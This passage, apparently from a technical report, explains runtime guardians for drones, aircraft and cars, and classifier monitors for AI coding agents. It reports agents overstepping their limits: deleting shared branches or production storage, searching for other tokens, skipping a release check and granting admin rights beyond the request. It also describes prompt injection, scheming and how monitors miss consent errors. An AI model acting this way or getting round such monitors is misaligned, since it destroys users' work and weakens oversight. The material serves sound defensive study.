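These proofs hold for the equations, which a real drone may not match. The models have only one or two dimensions, and the airspace case ignores altitude. Slagel and colleagues state in both papers that they don't address the many difficulties of deploying the method in industry. An engineer still has to show that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and that the sensors measure distance correctly.

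### Checking the fallback while it runs

The theorem also requires a fallback that somebody has already verified. Braking in a straight line is easy to verify, but steering fifteen converging aircraft away from each other is not. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof with a check during operation. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.)

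In this design, the policy proposes a single command. A second controller, which can also be unverified, extends that command into a full plan that ends somewhere the system can safely remain, such as parked at the roadside. The guardian simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the guardian stores it and runs its first command, which is the one the policy proposed. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the guardian instead runs the next command from the last plan it stored.

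The safety proof relies on the guardian starting with one safe plan and replacing it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow. A guardian that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second theorem about when the policy keeps full control. It does so if the policy's commands always leave some safe plan available, the second controller always finds such a plan, and the guardian always accepts it. These conditions are demanding, and when the second controller fails to find a safe plan that exists, the guardian blocks a harmless command.

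Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. Their second controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which most earlier analysis had examined with only two aircraft. When the networks controlled three aircraft without the guardian, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. With the guardian, the closest approach was 1,602 feet, above the required minimum of 1,500. With four aircraft, both arrangements were safe. The networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the guardian let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their intended routes.

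With fifteen aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, half a foot above the 1,500-foot minimum. That margin is credible only because the guardian's predictions used the same flight model as the simulation. A real aircraft would deviate from the model, so the guardian would have to check every state the aircraft might reach. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simple robots in about two milliseconds, but they consider it currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

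Even the simpler check needs a lot of computing. The laptop used in the study simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time. In the two seconds between decisions, a single processor at that rate could simulate about seven seconds of flight for all fifteen aircraft, but crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. If the guardian often ran out of time, the aircraft would still be safe, but they would spend much of the flight following old plans.

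### Changing the action as little as possible

A switching guardian intervenes abruptly because the policy has full control until the fallback takes over. A *filtering guardian* instead replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Hobbs and colleagues list the smoothness of such filters as one reason runtime assurance is growing more popular.

The designer first chooses a function *h* of the system's state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. This *control barrier function* measures the remaining safety margin. At each moment, the guardian picks the action *u* that solves this problem:

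minimise |u − u_proposed|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The first part keeps the change to the policy's action as small as possible. The condition limits how fast the margin *h* can shrink, and the constant α sets that limit as a fraction of the remaining margin per second. The allowed rate therefore falls as the margin gets smaller, and it is zero when *h* reaches zero.

Suppose a robot is approaching a wall and must stay at least 5 m away. If *d* is its distance from the wall and *u* is its speed, then h = d − 5 and dh/dt = −u. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes −u ≥ −0.5(d − 5), or u ≤ 0.5(d − 5). At 15 m, the highest permitted speed is 5 m/s, so the guardian cuts a proposed speed of 8 m/s to 5 m/s.

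| Distance from wall | Highest permitted speed | Result if the policy proposes 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 10 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 21 m | 8 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 15 m | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 7 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 5 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

If the policy keeps proposing 8 m/s, the robot slows smoothly. Within 21 m, its margin halves about every 1.4 seconds and never reaches zero.

The example assumes the guardian can set the speed directly. But a car doing 20 m/s at 15 m from the wall can't drop to 5 m/s instantly, so no available action satisfies the condition and the problem has no solution. Mehmood and colleagues say that barrier filters can become unsafe in this way, and that the numerical solver may also perform poorly on a hard problem.

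Designers can avoid the first failure by including the stopping distance in *h*. For a car that can brake at 5 m/s², they could use h = d − 5 − v²/10, where *v* is the speed. The guardian now controls the acceleration, and full braking keeps *h* constant, so the condition has at least one solution whenever *h* is zero or positive. A filtering guardian therefore needs the same envelope calculation as a switching one.

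The choice of α determines how early the guardian intervenes. With this *h*, if a car is holding a steady 20 m/s, the filter starts braking gently at 85 m from the wall when α is 0.5, and at 55 m when α is 2. A switching guardian with no delay would not intervene until 45 m, and would then brake fully. Passengers might prefer the gentler braking, but the filter starts restricting the policy much earlier.

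### Ground-collision avoidance in service

The best-known switching guardian in service is the F-16's Auto GCAS. According to Hook and Skoog's NASA slide presentation, *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, research on ground-collision avoidance for fighters ran from the mid-1980s to 2011, the US Air Force put the system into its F-16 fleet in 2014 and 2015, and the F-35 fleet received it in late 2019.

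Auto GCAS reads the aircraft's position and motion, predicts the paths its escape manoeuvres would follow, and compares them with a simplified profile of the terrain ahead, allowing for uncertainty in both. It commands an escape when the time left to evade runs out. In the 2016 rescue over Arizona, the student pilot was unconscious and could not respond to two cockpit warnings or the instructor's radio calls. The system acted during the instructor's third call.

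Hook and Skoog credit the fighter system with saving nine lives by the time of their presentation. These rescues are good evidence that the method works outside simulation, but calculating its miss rate would also require a count of the ground collisions that the system should have prevented and didn't.

From 2012, NASA restructured the software to work on other vehicles, including small drones. It later added guardians to keep the vehicle within a permitted area and to handle forced landings. When an aircraft has several guardians, two may command incompatible manoeuvres. For example, an aircraft with a failed engine may need to descend towards a landing site while the ground-collision guardian commands a climb.

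NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) resolves such conflicts with a component called the *moral compass*. Each guardian sends a manoeuvre request with a rating of how serious the consequences at stake are, and the moral compass selects the request rated most serious. Its rules specify when safety takes priority over the mission, and when protecting human life takes priority over saving the aircraft. Another component checks the sensor data for consistency, and a second switch handles emergencies in which the data are unreliable.

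Hook and Skoog prefer several simple guardians to one that handles everything, because simple ones are easier to verify and the combination is more robust. ASTM formed a working group to capture the EVAA concept, and the group's work became the 2017 edition of F3269. EVAA grew out of the F-16 research, but the fighter system made the nine rescues. The presentation shows EVAA on a 115-pound test drone.

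### Comparing fields in digital actions

Guardians for digital actions mostly approve or refuse an action rather than adjust it. A digital action has no stopping distance, and there is usually no slightly different version that would be safe. A filter can reduce a speed from 8 to 5, but changing one digit of an account number would send the money to someone else.

The simplest kind is a *rule engine*, a program that compares the fields of a proposed action with fixed values or records. For a payment, it might require that the account number matches the supplier's entry in the vendor database, that the amount matches the invoice, and that the invoice is still unpaid. A single rule requiring the environment named in the task to match that of the storage volume would have blocked the PocketOS deletion, because the task concerned staging and the volume held production data.

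A rule engine always gives the same verdict for the same input, and the agent's reasons can't change that verdict because they aren't part of the input. But the engine can only check what its fields contain. If someone had labelled the production volume as staging, the deletion would have passed. The engine also can't check requirements that don't correspond to any field, such as "delete only what the user no longer needs".

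Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), propose a way to apply explicit rules to less tidy decisions. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment, separates the question of which types of action are permissible from the choice of a particular action. It has three modules:

- The *moral module* applies written rules to the situation and produces a list of permitted action types, such as "report a risk of harm".
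- The *decision-making module* contains the policy, which chooses a specific action to achieve its goal within those types.
- The *guard* checks whether the specific action really belongs to a permitted type, and blocks it if not.

The moral module's rules are defaults, so each holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. At first, the only rule that applies is to protect private data, including the patient's location, so the system does nothing. A human overseer responds that it should have reported the foreseeable harm. The moral module then adds a rule requiring such reports and ranks it above the privacy rule. Because the rules are explicit, anyone can see which one was missing and what the module added.

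Next, the patient asks the therapist not to intervene. Another rule favours following a patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked it against the rule on reporting harm, so the moral module permits either course and the policy selects one. If the policy selects reporting the risk and proposes to call a number, the guard can refuse the call unless it is an emergency number.

That last check is a simple comparison of fields, and engineers could verify it completely. The step before it is much less secure, because it relies on the unverified policy to report any risk of self-harm. A designer who wanted a guarantee would have to rank the two rules in advance. Jahn and colleagues also acknowledge that matching an action to a type can be difficult, and that for some applications the guard's answer will be probabilistic at best. They have built two proof-of-concept versions, one for reinforcement learning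 and one for language models, but have not yet evaluated the full architecture.

### Guardians with and without machine learning

GRACE's therapist also has to recognise that a patient's message expresses an intention to self-harm before any rule about harm can apply. If it uses a neural network to do this, the rules depend on the network's accuracy. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) bases its main distinction between guarded systems on this kind of dependence.

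In an *assuredly guarded* system, the guardian uses no machine learning to perceive the world or act on it, so engineers can verify it with conventional methods, in the best cases well enough to call it "possibly perfect". In an *unassuredly guarded* system, the guardian relies on machine learning, usually for perception.

A drone that has to stay inside a fixed area can have an assured guardian, because conventional navigation gives its position and conventional guidance can turn it back. A self-driving car is harder to guard. Its guardian needs the positions of pedestrians and other vehicles, which normally come from neural networks. Engineers can verify the calculation that compares a planned manoeuvre with these positions, but not that the positions are right. Giving the guardian separate neural networks doesn't solve the problem, because when they disagree with the car's networks, the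 guardian's may be the ones that are wrong.

The guardian could use a simpler picture of the world instead. Many cars have emergency braking that reacts to obstacles ahead, which engineers can build without machine learning. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Sudden braking is also a crude response that passengers won't accept often.

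Another option is to change the job so that a simple guardian is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track instead of a shared road, which removes most of what its guardian would have to perceive. Similarly, a company can have its agent request payments through a form with fixed fields, so that the guardian never has to interpret an email.

Where the job can't change, Bloomfield and Rushby favour using a guardian with machine learning to handle most problems early and gently, backed by an assured guardian that acts only as a last resort. The case for safety rests on the assured guardian, and the machine-learning guardian makes its interventions rare enough to tolerate. In their example, a car's policy classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The assured guardian detects only an obstruction and would brake hard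 at the last moment. The machine-learning guardian also treats the object as an unknown obstruction, but it can change lanes well before then. Similarly, nuclear power stations have a limitation system that tries to correct problems before the shutdown system has to act.

A rule engine that compares a payment with a database record counts as assured in this sense, because it uses no machine learning. But somebody has to keep the database correct. If a language model fills in the fields by reading invoices, the guardian is no longer assured, even though its rules haven't changed.

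### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in emergencies. The report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a second-by-second account.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 m/s, the speed in the braking example above. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away. Even moderate braking would have stopped the car in less than half that distance. The system did not brake, because it misidentified her and wrongly predicted where she was going.

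The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between unknown object and vehicle. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, as an unknown object at 1.5 seconds, and as a bicycle again at 1.2 seconds. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily across the road. It usually assumed that a newly classified object was standing still, and that a vehicle or bicycle it had tracked briefly was travelling along the next lane. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

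The system judged an object dangerous if its predicted path crossed the car's. That test is sound, but the predicted paths did not cross until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the system placed the woman partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her. Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". They blame a particularly poor method of combining the sensors' results. They add that developers now use better methods, but that nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for those either.

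The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the woman was about 22 m away. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and stopping at that rate would have taken about 27 m. Two design decisions kept the car from braking hard. The system suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, without alerting the operator, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. It also would not brake hard just to reduce the impact if braking within the limit could not prevent a collision.

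About 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked back at the road only about a second before the collision. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Police estimated that the car could have braked at 0.92 g on that road. Assuming a 0.3-second delay, braking that hard from the moment the system recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 19 mph.

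The car also had a second guardian, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. It could detect pedestrians with its own radar and camera, so errors in Uber's classification would not have affected it. But it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which system's command to follow if both commanded braking.

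Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the pedestrian feature was specified to work only up to 43 mph, about the car's speed at that point. In a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly, which supports the simulation's result. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety.

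Uber resolved both of the original obstacles by moving its radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. When testing on public roads resumed in December 2018, nine months after the crash, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's system drove.

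## Guardians that are language models

A force-push replaces the history of a shared code repository and can erase colleagues' work, but developers sometimes want one. A rule engine that checks only the command must either block force-pushes that users asked for or let agents run them unasked. To tell these cases apart, a guardian has to interpret the user's request, which is written in ordinary language. Claude Code and Codex both use a second language model for this. Engineers can't verify such a guardian, so they have to measure how often it is wrong.

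### Actions that depend on the request

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. Anthropic adapted five cases from it to show what Claude Code's auto mode should block.

| Situation | What the agent did | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked it to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a repository) | Listed the branches on the shared server and issued a delete for those that matched a pattern | The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine |
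| The user said "cancel my job" | Chose the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it | The job might belong to someone else |
| A login failed partway through a task | Searched configuration files for other access tokens | The tokens might be meant for other tasks |
| The agent wanted to share a script for debugging | Prepared to post it on an outside code-sharing site | The script might be confidential |
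| A safety check stopped a software release | Tried again with an option that skips the check | The release could affect shared systems |

A rule engine could catch the third case, which closely resembles the PocketOS incident, by looking for the option that skips the check. It could not settle the first two, because the delete command does not show which branches or which job the user meant.

In these cases the agent was trying to finish the user's task, which Anthropic calls *overeager* behaviour. Anthropic lists three other reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent might make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy, it might have been redirected by a prompt injection, or the model might be misaligned and have a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the guardian for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. The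 guardian can still block an action taken for any of these reasons if the action itself looks wrong.

### From block rule to verdict

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, with a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier's instructions are a fixed template with three parts that users can change: a description of the systems they trust, a list of block rules and a list of exceptions. For each action that reaches it, the classifier follows these steps:

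1. It works out what the action would really do. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier evaluates the program. It treats several commands joined together as one action.
2. It compares the action with the block rules.
3. It looks for an exception. The default exceptions are narrow, and include installing software packages that the project already lists.
4. It checks whether the user authorised the action.

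The fourth step treats anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to act. In one incident Anthropic reports from its own offices, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. Assigning that role is sometimes legitimate, but the classifier blocked it here because it went far beyond the request.

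Anthropic's current configuration guide divides the block rules into two kinds. A *soft deny* does not apply if an exception covers the action or the user's message directly and specifically describes it. A *hard deny* applies whatever the user says. The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

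The description of trusted systems determines what counts as outside. By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the repository addresses the user had configured for that folder when the session started. Addresses added during the session stay untrusted, so an agent can't make a destination acceptable by adding it to the list. Users can extend the boundary by describing other trusted systems in prose, and Anthropic suggests writing the description as they would for a new engineer. Until users name their sensitive systems, the classifier relies on rough signs, such as "prod" in a server's name. This has the same weakness as a rule engine's field comparison, because a production server with an uninformative name may not get the extra protection.

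### A fast stage and a slow one

A language model usually judges better if it reasons before answering, but reasoning about every command would be slow and expensive. The classifier therefore works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to err towards blocking. Actions it does not flag run immediately. If it flags an action, it receives the same input again with a new final instruction to reason carefully, and its second verdict decides whether the action runs. Since almost all of the input is unchanged, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

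Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The overeager actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

| | False-block rate, real calls | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
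| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The fast stage flags 850 of 10,000 harmless actions, and the reasoning stage releases 810 of those, leaving 40 blocked. The reasoning stage also releases some dangerous actions. The fast stage flags 93.4% of overeager actions, and the reasoning stage releases about 11% of those, leaving 83% of the total blocked. For synthetic leaks, the fast stage flags 98.2% and the reasoning stage releases 4% of those, leaving 94.3% blocked. Because the reasoning stage never examines actions that the fast stage passed, adding it can raise the miss rate but cannot lower it.

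Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 harmless actions and 20 overeager ones. The fast stage alone would stop about 19 of the 20 but mistakenly refuse 850 harmless ones. With both stages, the guardian would stop between 16 and 17 and mistakenly refuse 40. The reasoning stage avoids nearly 400 mistaken refusals for each extra dangerous action it lets through. A developer whose agent can at worst waste an afternoon's work would readily accept that. The owner of a production database might not, and a builder could make the fast stage's refusals final for the few most severe types of action.

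Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", although 52 cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action themselves. All these rates are for the March 2026 version. Anthropic has since changed the rules and some of the classifier's inputs, and its current documentation lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default model.

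### What the guardian may read

In Claude Code's auto mode, the guardian is a classifier that receives only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and the project's standing instructions. A line in those instructions such as "never force push" therefore applies to both the agent and the guardian. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and everything its tools returned, such as the contents of files and web pages.

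Removing the agent's prose prevents it from persuading the classifier to approve an action. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a target definitely belonged to it, and a language model that reads such a claim may accept it. Removing the tool results defends against prompt injection, because planted instructions usually arrive in content that a tool has fetched. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still reject the action because the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent to an outside address.

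Anthropic compared this arrangement with two others:

- When the classifier also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing.
- When it received only the tool calls, it had the lowest miss rate of all, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

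Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the gain is unknown. The direction makes sense, though, because the classifier can't recognise consent without the user's messages. It therefore misses fewer dangerous actions but also refuses actions the user requested.

Hiding tool results from the classifier removes *provenance*, the record of where a piece of information came from. If an agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier has no way to distinguish a name the agent found by querying the cluster from one it made up. Hiding results can also withhold information that would have led the classifier to refuse an action. According to Anthropic's guide, the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier leave out command output. If the agent runs a command that shows a repository is public, the classifier doesn't receive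 that result and treats the repository as private unless the repository's host and name suggest otherwise.

The PocketOS deletion shows which errors this design can and can't catch. A guardian with auto mode's inputs would have received the developer's request, which concerned staging, and a call to delete storage that nobody had asked to delete. That should have been enough for a refusal. But if the developer had asked the agent to delete the staging storage and the agent had picked the production volume by mistake, the only evidence of the mistake might have been in a tool result that the guardian never received.

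One remedy is to give the guardian selected facts about the environment, such as a repository's current state or whether a push's destination is public. Anthropic added these two facts after outside testers found attacks that the classifier missed. A short status report leaves much less room for planted instructions than a whole web page. However, someone has to decide in advance which facts matter, and getting them for a cloud provider's storage volumes would require a separate lookup in the provider's records.

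The agent still needs to read the tool results that are hidden from the guardian, so Claude Code has a second defence, a *probe* that scans each result before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and keep to what the user asked. To succeed, an injection has to get past the probe, persuade the agent, and produce a tool call that the classifier labels as both safe and in line with the request.

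### When one agent instructs another

When an agent delegates work, its own prose takes the place of the user's message, so the user's words are no longer separate from the agent's. Claude Code checks the original task when the agent delegates it. But agents can also exchange messages after the work has started, and a later message might add an instruction that the task didn't contain. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier now reviews each of these messages before delivery.

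When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews its whole history of actions and can attach a warning to the results, which is weaker than a veto. But the classifier has already reviewed each of those actions individually, so the main remaining risk is that the results mislead the first agent.

### Judging requests to leave a sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It judges only requests to run something outside the sandbox, so its job is narrower than the classifier's. The reviewer is a separate Codex agent that considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It approves some risky actions if the user explicitly asked for them. At release it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and working out what the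 user wanted, which suggests that this kind of guardian should improve as models do.

One argument for a separate reviewer is that developers optimise the main agent to complete tasks, so it may treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer has no task to complete and only has to decide whether the action should run.

The published results use *recall*, the share of dangerous actions that the guardian refuses, which is 100% minus the miss rate.

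| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% refused |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three types of attack | 99.3% refused |
| Synthetic prompt injections, all types | 90.2% refused |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | at least one action refused in 96.1% of cases |

For the first row, Trębacz and colleagues compared Auto-review's verdicts with requests that employees had approved in March 2026. Auto-review refused the remaining 0.9%. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so 0.9% is a false-block rate only if the employees were right to approve every request.

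The third row covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The fourth adds destructive deletions and tampering with data, and recall drops by about nine percentage points. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the apparent misses come from doubtful labels in the test. But a deletion's seriousness depends on what the data was worth to its owner, and the PocketOS agent also took its deletion for a minor repair. For a builder who worries mostly about lost data, the fourth row's 90.2% recall is the more relevant figure.

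The test in the last row is easier because the guardian succeeds if it would refuse at least one action in a sequence. It therefore gets several chances, and the refusal may come after the harmful step.

Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. Real overeager actions tend to look like sensible problem-solving, which may make them harder to recognise than invented ones. The false-block rates aren't directly comparable either, because OpenAI's covers only requests to leave the sandbox, which made up about 7% of actions in its snapshot of internal use, while Anthropic describes its sample simply as tool calls.

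Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security, and they don't expect this class of system to provide deterministic guarantees. Their testers misled it into approving commands that the user had not approved. They also say that it does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could submit a request that looks harmless. Anthropic says that auto mode's classifier can catch a model that conceals its reasoning if the resulting action breaks a block rule. The classifier could miss an action that looks innocent, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning might still find the intention.

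### Company rules in plain language

In both coding agents, the user's consent can make a risky action acceptable. A company may also have rules that no employee can waive, and the lawyers or compliance staff who write them may not program. Google's *semantic governance policies*, in preview in November 2026, let these staff write the rules in English, and a language model enforces the text directly.

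In the sequence Google Cloud's overview describes, the agent sends its context to its model, and the model replies with a proposed tool call. A gateway between the agent and the model intercepts the reply and sends the call to a policy engine, along with the company's rules and the conversation so far. In the engine, a language model checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the engine replaces the call with a denial and a reason, so the agent never receives the call.

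*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of an agent that works for a finance team. One company rule says that, before the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". Google's engine allows an email to the company's controller. It denies one to an outside investor even if the user wants it sent, because an action must both follow the company's rules and match the user's request. The agent also reads a planning document with a hidden instruction to delete a folder of draft forecasts. The engine denies the deletion because the user never requested it. This second check runs by default, even if the company has written no rules.

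The engine gets its facts from the conversation and the agent's instructions, so Google advises customers to put any fact that a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings release, in the instructions. If the date changes and nobody updates the instructions, the engine will apply the rule to the wrong period. One of Google's sample rules allows shipments only to already validated addresses. The engine can look for evidence of validation in the conversation, but a rule engine with access to the address database could check the record.

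Google's engine reads more of the conversation than Anthropic's classifier does. If the history it receives includes tool results, it has better information about provenance, but text planted in those results can also reach it. Neither the overview nor the set-up guide, Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, gives a miss rate or false-block rate that would show which effect is larger.

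A company can measure some of this in *dry run* mode, where the engine records its verdicts and reasons but blocks nothing. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat recommends starting there because a language model's verdicts may vary. Reading the denials will reveal mistaken ones fairly quickly. Finding actions that the engine should have blocked is more work, since they are among the approvals, which are likely to be far more numerous.

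The guide's sample settings make the gateway fail closed if the engine is unavailable. The engine doesn't support streamed responses, in which a model sends its answer piece by piece, so complete mediation depends on configuring every agent to call its model without streaming. Each review also costs money, because providers charge for language models by the token, or word fragment. In the guide's sample log entry, approving one refund used 1,859 tokens, nearly all of them input.

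Some of Google's examples don't need a language model. One rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, so the engine should reject a refund of $89. A rule engine can compare two numbers without error, but Google's engine uses a language model, and Google Cloud warns that a rule's wording affects how the model applies it. It recommends stating exact limits, avoiding weak expressions such as "try to avoid", and making sure that two rules don't set different thresholds. It would be safer to enforce the $75 limit in code and use the language model only to judge whether the customer asked for a refund.

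### Vague requests taken as consent

In most of the missed overeager actions that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier correctly identified the dangerous step, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of changes that colleagues review before it joins the shared code). That might involve a force-push, but the user hadn't mentioned one. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier took that approval to cover the new one. It accepted something that resembled consent without checking whether it covered everything the action would affect.

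This would explain why the reasoning stage releases dangerous actions that the fast stage had flagged. Its purpose is to find good reasons to lift a block, and a loosely related request can look like one. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried made the classifier worse overall. A classifier that required an exact description of every action would refuse much of what users want, because people delegate work to an agent partly to avoid spelling out each step.

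Under Anthropic's rule, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. The misses come from applying the rule to requests that fall between the two. A user can help by naming the exact action and its target, which also gives the guardian something to compare with the call.

For the most damaging actions, a builder can set a hard deny, which blocks the action even if the user consents to it. Misreading a user's request therefore can't let the action through. But a language model still decides whether the rule covers an action, so it can fail to recognise a leak. Claude Code also has deny rules that match the text of a command before the classifier runs, and no later verdict can override them. These rules don't depend on a model's interpretation, but they block only the forms of a command that their author anticipated.

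The choice matters most for organisations. Anthropic's guide warns that one developer's exception can override a company-wide soft deny, a kind of weakening that the root policy in EBL-Core rules out. A company that never wants an agent to delete production storage should therefore put that rule in the centrally managed deny list, and keep the deletion credentials out of the agent's reach in case the rule fails to block a deletion.

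## What happens after a refusal, and when to ask a person

After a guardian blocks a deletion, the agent still has an unfinished task and will propose something else. Similarly, an aircraft still has to fly after its guardian rejects a command. How well a veto works therefore depends on the fallback that follows it.

### Choosing a physical fallback

A moving machine needs a fallback that ends in a state where it can safely remain. Hobbs and colleagues give several examples. A car or an aircraft that lands vertically can come to rest in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can fly in a circle that it has already checked for obstacles. A spacecraft can enter an orbit that stays clear of its neighbours.

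A smaller set of manoeuvres is easier to verify. The F-16's Auto GCAS has only one, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5g. Pilots recognise it from their own training, which helped them trust the system. A related system for avoiding mid-air collisions chooses among nine manoeuvres, and ground-avoidance designs for less agile aircraft may consider three or more. When there are several, a popular rule is to wait until only one would still work and then use it, which leaves the policy in control for as long as possible.

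A fallback can also cause an accident. The F-16 system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Pulling up sharply while connected to a tanker could destroy both aircraft.

In some designs, the fallback is to abandon the mission. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of unmanned cargo aircraft that fly over unpopulated land. If the aircraft leaves its permitted area, the guardian terminates the flight so that it cannot reach a populated area.

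### Handing control back

An *unlatched* guardian returns control to the policy as soon as the danger condition clears. A *latched* guardian keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS is latched and holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground. Other systems wait for a fixed time or a particular configuration, or require a person to reset them.

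An unlatched guardian can switch control between the policy and the fallback very quickly. Suppose a drone's fallback takes over at a height of 55 m and climbs at 2 m/s, while the policy keeps trying to descend at 2 m/s. If the guardian checks ten times a second and also returns control at 55 m, control could switch at every check. This *chatter* wears out the machinery and can interrupt other equipment on board.

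The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, using different thresholds for taking control and returning it. If the fallback takes control at 55 m and returns it at 65 m, each climb and each descent lasts five seconds, so control switches every five seconds instead of ten times a second. A wider gap reduces the switching further but interrupts the policy's task for longer.

Hysteresis does not stop the policy from repeatedly trying to descend. After enough recoveries, it makes sense to keep the fallback in control until someone has found the fault. Software agents need a similar limit, because an agent can propose a refused action again within seconds.

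### Refusing with a reason

The simplest response to a dangerous proposal is to end the agent's run, but then a single false block stops the whole task. At auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 harmless reviewed actions would have about a 55% chance of being stopped by mistake, if the errors were independent.

Claude Code instead returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and tells it to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says that the agent then usually recovers from a false block with one retry. In most sessions the reason is just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration".

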